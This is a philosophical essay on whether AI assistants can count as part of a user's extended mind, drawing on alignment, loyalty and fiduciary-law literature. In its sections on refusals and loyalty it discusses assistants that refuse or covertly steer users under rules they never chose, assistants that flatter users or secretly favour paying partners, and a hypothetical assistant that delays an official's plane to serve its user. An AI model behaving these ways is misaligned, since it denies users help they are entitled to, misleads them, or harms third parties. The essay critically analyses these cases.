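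A refusal can also carry out a person's own wishes. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without being lured to his death, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Similarly, a user might ask her assistant at noon not to help her write to her former husband after midnight, whatever she says then. OpenAI's ranking makes this difficult because a later instruction from the user replaces an earlier one that it contradicts, so she can cancel the restriction at midnight. To bind herself, she needs someone who outranks her, such as an operator whose app offers the restriction and doesn't let her lift it until morning.

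Ulysses ordered his crew to keep him tied to the mast even if he begged to be released, so refusing a person can be compatible with serving them. But users didn't choose most of the developer's overrides and don't know what they are. Accepting a company's terms of service is a poor substitute for giving an order like Ulysses's, so his example doesn't justify rules that users never asked for.

Perhaps the best reply to the argument is that the assistant could be part of a user's mind just for the tasks it reliably performs. Someone who builds spreadsheets with an assistant every day never triggers the rule about bombs. Likewise, nobody thinks a colour-blind man's inability to tell red from green means that the rest of his sight isn't his.

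This reply works only if the user can roughly predict the refusals. If the assistant sometimes helps her think about her drinking and sometimes sends her to a doctor, and she can't tell which it will do, its help isn't readily available, and easy access is one of the trust-and-glue conditions. Retiring a model ends access altogether, but it doesn't show that the model was never part of anyone's mind, just as a stroke that destroys a memory doesn't show that the memory was never the patient's own.

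### What refusals are like for users

Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had encountered refusals. Both groups also rated the effects of refusals described to them, on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average ratings were close to the middle of the scale, at 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals. Participants rated the long-term effects higher (4.07) than the effects in the first few hours (3.49).

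In interviews, one user who thought of the chatbot as a machine still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help him in an online quarrel. Another felt that he was losing a friend. A third, who had mentioned his drinking, felt infantilised when the chatbot suggested a doctor, since he already knew he could see one. He also began to wonder what would happen to the information he had disclosed.

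One woman preferred flat refusals to gentle changes of subject, even though the refusals had made her feel ashamed, because she could recognise them. The changes of subject were "camouflaged" in paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI moved from flat refusals towards "safe completion", which aims to give as much help as is safe, and said it expected this to make responses more transparent. Her experience suggests that safe completion could also replace open refusals with omissions that users may not notice, unless the response includes a note of what was left out.

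People can change their minds about a refusal. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user was afraid to call a crisis line because it might send the police. The professionals generally supported such referrals, but one warned that a depressed person could conclude even the AI didn't want to help.

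Users and professionals in Tang and colleagues' study both wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a crisis and to ask what a person means before refusing. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) proposes a similar procedure, in which the chatbot explains its limits early and moves towards other help in stages. Ni and Yang call the distress that a sudden refusal can cause "abrupt refusal secondary harm", a concept they offer for researchers to test. Tang and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because their sample was small and their examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences.

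The reactions nevertheless bear on whether these chatbots were part of their users' minds. People seldom feel betrayed when they can't remember a name. Several interviewees had treated the chatbot as a friend or an ally, and one heard flat refusals as messages from a corporation. Some users may get that impression only when the chatbot refuses and its sudden change of voice reminds them that somebody else sets the rules.

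### Is an override interference with thought?

If an assistant is part of its user's mind, a company that changes or withdraws it may be interfering with her thinking. In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), Palermos returns to the view he shares with Carter that damaging something that is part of a person's mind could be assault. He limits this to devices that the owner uses for mental tasks through continual two-way interaction. This excludes the lamp over his desk but not his laptop, and many assistants would seem to qualify. He accepts that changing the law in this way would be highly contentious, and that it is unclear how to decide which devices count.

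Chalmers has made a similar remark about stolen smartphones. In *The ethics of extension*, Stronge (2026) quotes it and objects that Clark and Chalmers overlook the companies that control what such devices do. He asks what it means to pay monthly rent for access to part of one's mind. His remedies include public or cooperative ownership, and assistants that people run on their own machines, where no company could retire them.

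When OpenAI retired a model, though, it stopped providing a service and damaged nothing its users owned, which isn't much like smashing a laptop. Clark and Chalmers allowed that a man's partner could hold some of his beliefs. If she leaves him, he loses those beliefs, but she hasn't assaulted him. A company has less right than she does to end the relationship, because it has no private life to protect. But anyone who objects to a retirement still has to show that the company had a duty to keep providing the model, and the extended mind thesis doesn't establish that duty.

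Bye and Kuhlmann appeal instead to cognitive liberty, a person's right to control her mental processes without interference. They think this right applies even if an assistant only supports its user's thinking, because disrupting the conditions under which she reasons still needs a justification proportionate to what she loses. This avoids the dispute about where minds end. They also object that the company imposing a change also decides whether it counts as interference.

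In their view, commentators should have listened to what users protesting over GPT-4o said they had lost, instead of treating the protests as symptoms of unhealthy dependence. They argue that some neurodivergent people think better in long conversations with an assistant, where they don't have to read faces or manage the impression they make. A woman who says she could organise her ideas with GPT-4o but can't with its successor is well placed to judge the difference.

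She is less well placed to judge whether the model was harming her, because people can be grateful for an answer that misleads them. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that AI can cause serious harm and that researchers have no settled way to tell an extended mind from a harmful dependency. Cognitive liberty therefore gives a company reason to ask its users before it changes a model, but their answers can't always decide whether it should.

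The interests of other people also limit cognitive liberty. If a man asks his assistant how to track his former partner's phone, her safety justifies a refusal whether or not the assistant is part of his mind. If it is, asking might be a way of thinking about her, and the refusal would look like censorship of his thoughts. The law generally leaves him free to imagine harming her, but one reason we leave thoughts alone is that they can do little by themselves, whereas the assistant's answer would help him find her. On privacy, Palermos similarly suggests that the data in an integrated device might deserve absolute legal protection, but allows that there may be a case for an exception to prevent a terrorist attack.

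Refusals meant to protect users themselves need more care, because users may know their own situation better than the developer does. The man who mentioned his drinking was in no evident danger, and the chatbot could have asked what he meant. An open refusal does less damage than hidden steering, because users can explain themselves or go elsewhere. They can't object to hidden steering until somebody discovers the instruction.

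Developers retire models openly, but announcing a retirement doesn't give users another way to work. In May 2026, OpenAI gave users of its o3 model 90 days' notice. With that much notice, someone who had come to rely on GPT-4o could have tried other models on her own work while she could still compare them with it.

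## Intent alignment and loyalty as conditions for being part of a mind

One possible remedy for flattery, hidden payments and secret instructions is an assistant on its user's side. Researchers have described two versions. An intent-aligned assistant tries to do what its user wants, while a loyal one puts her interests before everyone else's, including its maker's. Someone who doubts that a company's product could be part of her mind might make an exception for an assistant that met one of these standards. Either standard could therefore be added to the trust-and-glue conditions for being part of a mind.

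### Trying to do what someone wants

The usual definition of intent alignment comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this property intent alignment, for example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

The definition concerns motives, not ability. Christiano's example is a human assistant who is doing her best. Suppose her employer prefers oranges, but she thinks he likes apples and buys him some. She is still aligned with him, because she was trying to get him what he wants. Telling her about the oranges would improve her work without making her more aligned. An aligned assistant tries to judge when to ask, weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the question would be. A travel agent who knows which hotel would suit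 a customer, and recommends another for the commission, is competent but not aligned.

Intent alignment also differs from obedience. If a user tells her assistant to delete every email from Anna, meaning a persistent saleswoman, an obedient assistant also deletes the emails from her sister Anna. An intent-aligned assistant would suspect that she didn't mean her sister's emails, and ask.

Intent alignment also does not guarantee that an assistant serves its user's good. An intent-aligned assistant may sincerely and skilfully help a woman put her savings into a café whose rent she cannot afford. Christiano leaves open whether "what she wants" means her momentary or her reflective interest. If it means what she wants right now, an assistant that showers her with praise could be intent-aligned. A well-meaning assistant could also change her wants by accident and then faithfully serve the new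 ones.

It is also unclear what an AI system is trying to do. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to assume that the system is trying to achieve whatever its developer trained it for. Natural selection optimized people for reproduction, yet few people try to have as many children as they can. Similarly, a developer could train a model on users' ratings without producing one that tries to get high ratings. The training signal therefore doesn't settle whether an assistant is intent-aligned.

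### Loyalty as a goal for designers

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, proposed loyalty as a standard for assistants when the leading examples were Siri and Alexa. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent, and prioritizes users' interests. A company that followed their criteria would not let its assistant prioritize recommendations that earn the company money. It would also disclose the system's goals so that users or auditors could compare them with the users' own. Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone would help much, because companies would either bury the notices in their terms of use or show so many that people ignored them.

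Someone can have either loyalty or intent alignment without the other. A travel agent might try to give his customers what they want because he needs good reviews, and stop as soon as a hotel offers him more than the reviews are worth. He is intent-aligned until then but never loyal, because loyalty is a standing commitment that covers what to do when interests conflict. Conversely, a loyal friend may refuse to lend money to a gambler who begs for it.

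Aguirre and colleagues expect a loyal AI to be even more loyal than a doctor or lawyer, because the AI presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect. But the company behind it does have interests. Aguirre and colleagues suggest tying the company's revenue to people's use of the assistant rather than to what the assistant does. For example, a phone maker could include the cost in the price of the phone, or a company could charge a subscription. The company would then have no reason to make the assistant favour hotels that pay it, but it would still have a reason to make the assistant flatter subscribers.

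Another of their criteria is that the assistant should ideally learn its user's values from her choices, asking her when necessary. If she talks to a companion app every evening, her choices would suggest that she values those conversations more than seeing her friends. The app could therefore meet this criterion while serving only her momentary interest, unless it asked her about this and she had thought about her answer.

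### Loyalty in fiduciary law

Lawyers have a more developed idea of loyalty. The legal scholar Jack Balkin explained on his blog, Balkinization (2014), that a fiduciary traditionally manages something valuable for a person who trusts him, and owes that person duties of loyalty and care. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin, 2020), he argues that the law should treat companies that collect and use people's data as "information fiduciaries", because people depend on and are vulnerable to these companies. He compares them to doctors and lawyers, an analogy that Haupt (2020) discusses in *Platforms as Trustees*.

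Benthall and Shekman (2023) explain in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* that fiduciary duties are useful where a contract can't cover everything. A patient can't specify in advance what her surgeon should do at every step, and couldn't tell whether the surgeon had done it. A general duty to act in the patient's interests covers what she can't specify. A user's instructions to an assistant are incomplete in the same way.

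The law has two models of what loyalty requires. Under the obedience model, a fiduciary follows the client's directions, while under the best-interests model, the fiduciary uses more discretion for the client's benefit. According to Benthall and Shekman, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), favour the best-interests model for technology companies because users can't understand complex systems well enough to direct them. An email provider follows this model when it keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted one by accident.

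Benthall and Shekman hold that an AI that met fiduciary standards would also be aligned, though an aligned AI might not meet them. A fiduciary must also stay within its role, for instance by collecting no more data than it needs. The claim that a fiduciary AI would be aligned is plausible if alignment means serving the user's best interests. It isn't true on Christiano's definition, because a system could serve a user's best interests against her wishes.

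*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange 2026) places fiduciary duties on the developer, not the assistant. The developer decides what the assistant remembers, how it behaves and when it changes, and users can't check whether these decisions serve them. Lange argues that the relationship between developer and user becomes fiduciary because developers design assistants that appear to act for users, and so invite users to rely on them. The four duties are loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Care includes looking for harms that build up too slowly for users to notice. Good faith limits the purposes for which a developer may revise the assistant, and candour requires the developer to tell users about important changes.

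A fiduciary can be disloyal without harming anyone. A trustee who invests her client's money in a business from which she profits has broken her duty even if the investment succeeds, because her own interest was at stake in the decision. Lange applies this idea to training. A developer that optimizes for signals of real benefit to users has no conflict of interest. One that optimizes for satisfaction at first fails only in its duty of care, because satisfaction is an imperfect measure of users' interests. It becomes disloyal if it knows about a flaw in this measure and leaves it uncorrected because a correction would reduce engagement. A developer that optimizes for retention or revenue has a conflict of interest from the start.

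A developer with such a conflict must eliminate it if possible, or else neutralize it, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the model behaves. If neither works, the developer must stop the activity. Lange thinks conflicts will be harder to neutralize in assistants than in financial advice. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice she gives, whereas a developer that trains a model for engagement builds its own interest into the answers.

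### Can a company be loyal to users and shareholders?

The best-known objection to information fiduciaries comes from Lina Khan and David Pozen. In *Symposium*, a summary of their case, they point out that directors of companies such as Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders. What is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, especially when only advertisers pay. Khan and Pozen add that Facebook provides a network rather than a professional's individual judgement, and that most users don't know how it classifies them, so they can hardly give informed consent. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they also worry about the effect on other reforms, because they fear that the fiduciary framework encourages complacency about the power of online platforms.

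Some of this applies less to assistants. When an assistant discusses a user's drinking or business plan, its work is much closer to a doctor's or lawyer's than Facebook's is. If she pays for a subscription, she is also the customer. But she may know no more about how the company trained the assistant than Facebook's users know about how Facebook classifies them, and the company still has shareholders.

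Benthall and Shekman reply that directors must keep the company within the law even if breaking it would benefit shareholders. A legal duty to users would be one more limit on how the company may make money. Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, agrees and points out that financial companies already operate under such duties. BlackRock, for example, managed $8.68 trillion for its customers at the end of 2020, although its directors owe loyalty to its shareholders. In Tuch's view, a company's temptation to exploit its customers is often the reason to impose fiduciary duties, not an obstacle to them. He accepts that strict duties could reduce a technology company's income, but thinks this might be good.

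These replies are convincing that such duties are legally possible, but less reassuring about whether they would work. An investor can compare her fund's returns with the market's, but a user has no similar benchmark for a year of advice about her marriage. Enforcement would depend heavily on measures such as those Lange proposes, including independent reviews of training and records of the company's reasons for each decision that affects users.

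Lange responds to Khan and Pozen by applying the duties only to assistants that people use over a long period, and by presenting these duties as an addition to competition policy, not a substitute. The narrower scope helps answer the complaint that Facebook isn't much like a doctor, but it doesn't remove the conflict with shareholders.

### What the law requires so far

Lawmakers have been slow to adopt a general duty of loyalty. In December 2018, more than a dozen US senators introduced a bill to make online services fiduciaries for their users, but neither that bill nor a 2021 version became law. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* describes national regulation as unlikely in the near term because of the push for deregulation in Washington. The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 imposed fiduciary duties on data intermediaries, which help people control the use of their data,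 but a company doesn't become a data intermediary just by offering an assistant.

Some newer laws forbid particular harms instead. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companies that offer a companion chatbot to tell users it is an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

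A company could openly favour hotels that pay it without breaking either law. Doing so secretly would be riskier because, as Aguirre and colleagues suggest, consumer protection agencies could treat it as a deceptive practice. These laws require companies to show some honesty and restraint, but not to put users first.

### Four conditions and six cases

What the law should demand of an assistant is a separate matter from what would make it part of somebody's mind. There are at least four possible views about whether the interests it serves matter to the latter:

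1. No condition on interests: a resource that meets the trust-and-glue conditions can be part of the user's mind whoever it serves.
2. Informed endorsement: the user must also know whose objectives it serves and be content, on reflection, to rely on it.
3. Intent alignment: it must also be trying to do what she wants.
4. Loyalty: it must also have a standing commitment to put her interests first.

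The table shows what each view implies for six cases, assuming that the external resources already meet the trust-and-glue conditions. The sponsored notebook is the version in which the printer hides the payments. The craving belongs to someone who wishes she didn't have it. The secretary has kept her employer's diary for twenty years and always puts his interests first.

| Is it part of the person's mind? | No condition on interests | Informed endorsement | Intent alignment | Loyalty |
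|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's original notebook | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sponsored notebook | Yes | The addresses, but not their order | No | No |
| Craving for cake, which spread genes in the past | Yes | No | No | No |
| Flattering assistant | Yes | Only if she knows it flatters her and is content with that | Perhaps, if "wants" means wants now | No |
| Refusing assistant | Yes, for tasks it performs predictably | Only if she knows the rules and accepts them | Not when it refuses, unless she asked for the limit | Only if it refuses for her sake |
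| Fully loyal secretary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without a condition on interests, whether something is part of a person's mind depends only on the role it plays in their thinking. Counting the sponsored notebook is awkward, but no more so than counting a false memory that a hypnotist planted in Inga. The secretary resembles the partner in Clark and Chalmers's close couple, though she may seem a stranger case. Anyone who finds it absurd to count her needs a reason for excluding her other than whose interests she serves.

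Informed endorsement has more appeal than the other added conditions. It leaves the decision to the user, and it excludes an assistant influenced by hidden payments but not one influenced by payments she knows about and accepts. But it also excludes the craving, which is part of her mind even though she disowns it, and it may exclude much of her memory. Few people know that practising some words in a category makes the others harder to recall, so few have given their memory informed endorsement. The condition could require only that she would endorse her memory if she knew the facts, but then it would no longer depend on anything she has decided.

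Restricting the condition to things outside the head would avoid these results, but it would give up the parity principle. Informed endorsement seems better suited to explaining when a person can regard a thought or a tool as truly her own. Like the craving, an assistant's hidden preference for one hotel chain could be part of her mind without her endorsing it.

Intent alignment and loyalty give the worst results. Both exclude Otto's original notebook, the example on which Clark and Chalmers built their argument. Christiano himself remarks that it may be meaningless to ask whether something is aligned with a person if it can't recognize or communicate with her. In the table, only the secretary clearly meets both conditions, and she has a mind of her own.

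### Only something separate can be loyal

Intent alignment and loyalty both describe a relationship between two parties. A helper can try to do what someone wants only if it has motives of its own that concern that person's wishes. It can be loyal to that person only if it could, at least in principle, put another party first. Inga's memory supplies the museum's address without trying to please her or being loyal to her. If it withheld the address while it considered whether telling her was in her interest, she might well conclude that someone else was in her head.

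An assistant that met either condition would therefore look more like a partner than a part of its user's mind. Christiano's analogy between an aligned AI and a human assistant supports this. The difficulty is more specific than the argument that an autonomous assistant is an agent in its own right, because the quality that was supposed to make the assistant part of the user's mind is a reason to think it is separate.

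A weaker version of the conditions would require only that nothing in the resource works against the user. Otto's notebook and Inga's memory of the address would both meet it, because neither has any aims. But this version nearly restates the exclusion argument and has the same counterexamples, such as the craving and the daughter's guilt about leaving the family shop.

A better reply is that a separate agent can still be part of someone's mind. The secretary has her own opinions and family, but she might still hold her employer's beliefs about his appointments. If so, her loyalty doesn't count against her being part of his mind, and she is part of it because she is reliable and he trusts her. Her loyalty may explain why he trusts her, but it isn't necessary. A secretary who despised her employer, but kept an equally good diary because she needed the salary, would hold the same beliefs for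 him.

Integration also comes in degrees, and the language of loyalty may fit the early stages better than the later ones. A new user explains what she wants, and the assistant tries to work it out, much as a new secretary does. After a year, it may finish her sentences as she would have, without either of them having to consider what she wants. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's measure of depth depends on how finely the contributions of person and machine alternate, which suggests how to place such cases between a conversation and a single train of thought.

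On this view, intent alignment would be a way for an assistant to become part of a mind, but not a condition it has to meet once it is part of one. The assistant could start by serving the user's aims as someone else's and end by working from the same aims as she does. This is probably the most attractive picture of an assistant as part of a mind, and it answers the objection that an aligned assistant must always remain a partner. But it doesn't make alignment necessary, because a flattering assistant can become just as closely integrated, as did Otto's notebook, which doesn't try to do anything.

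The remaining reply follows from Lange's placing fiduciary duties on the developer. The company is clearly separate from the user, so it can be loyal to her, while the assistant needn't be loyal to anyone. Similarly, the duties owed to a patient with an artificial hip belong to her doctors and the implant's maker, not to the hip. We could then say that an assistant is part of its user's mind only if the company behind it is loyal to her.

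This removes the problem of separateness, but it makes the limits of the user's mind depend on facts that may not affect her thinking. Suppose a loyal company's board decides one evening to favour shareholders from now on, but its engineers won't change the assistant for another month. The user's mind would shrink overnight, though her assistant answers exactly as it did the day before. A conflict of interest can exist without affecting any decision, as with the trustee whose investment succeeds. A rule about duties can sensibly forbid such conflicts, since clients can't see inside the trustee's head, but it is odd for what somebody believes to depend on them. If a surgeon restored Inga's lost memories only to bill her insurer, they would still be her memories.

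A company's loyalty could still affect whether its assistant becomes part of a user's mind. A developer that kept Lange's duties of good faith and candour would not revise its model for purposes that defeat users' reasonable expectations, and would give notice of important changes. This would make the assistant more stable, which matters because a standing belief needs a lasting store. It would also give users better grounds for accepting the assistant's answers without checking them. But an indifferent company whose product rarely changed might meet these conditions for extension just as well.

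### Loyalty and other people's claims

Complete loyalty to the user would be a doubtful aim even if it made an assistant part of the user's mind. Gabriel and colleagues describe alignment as a relationship among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant can go wrong by disproportionately favouring the developer at the user's expense, as in most of the cases that worry users. It can also go wrong by favouring the user at society's expense, or by restricting the user too much for the sake of a collective goal such as national security. And it can harm the user or society without benefiting anyone, for instance by breaking down.

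A completely loyal assistant would tend to favour the user at society's expense. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man mistakenly arranges dinner with a visiting secretary-general on the same evening as his twentieth anniversary dinner with his wife. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues answer that true loyalty would reflect the man's own values and manners, and that he wouldn't want the plane delayed. They also propose that designers set a minimum weight for other people's interests and some hard ethical limits.

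The first part of their answer works for considerate users. As they admit, it doesn't restrain people with bad aims, because an assistant that faithfully reflected a stalker's values would help him find his victim. The minimum weight and the hard limits would restrain him by making the assistant less than completely loyal.

Ordinary users can also cause trouble. Suppose everyone's assistant books tables at three restaurants for Saturday evening and cancels two at the last minute. Each user gains a little from the extra choice, but the restaurants are left with empty tables. Users would also find it harder to get a table, so assistants that always put their own users first could leave all users worse off.

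Gabriel and colleagues accept that the idea of an assistant presumably allows some partiality towards its user, as we expect of a secretary or a lawyer. But they rule out disproportionate favour, and they think that what is proportionate should be determined by people's rights and by principles reached through a fair public process. That process mostly doesn't exist yet, and in the meantime developers make many of these decisions themselves. A company that profits when its assistant refuses a request may describe the refusal as protecting society.

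Gabriel and colleagues' account of alignment doesn't require the developer to benefit. An assistant with strong privacy protections might serve users and harm nobody else while depriving the company of valuable data. Gabriel and colleagues say such an assistant could be aligned but not commercially viable. The same might be true of an assistant that told a user she no longer needed her subscription.

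If loyalty were a condition for being part of a mind, an assistant that refused to help a man track his former partner would not meet it, because the assistant put her safety before his wishes. But his own conscience might stop him for the same reason, and that conscience would still be part of his mind.
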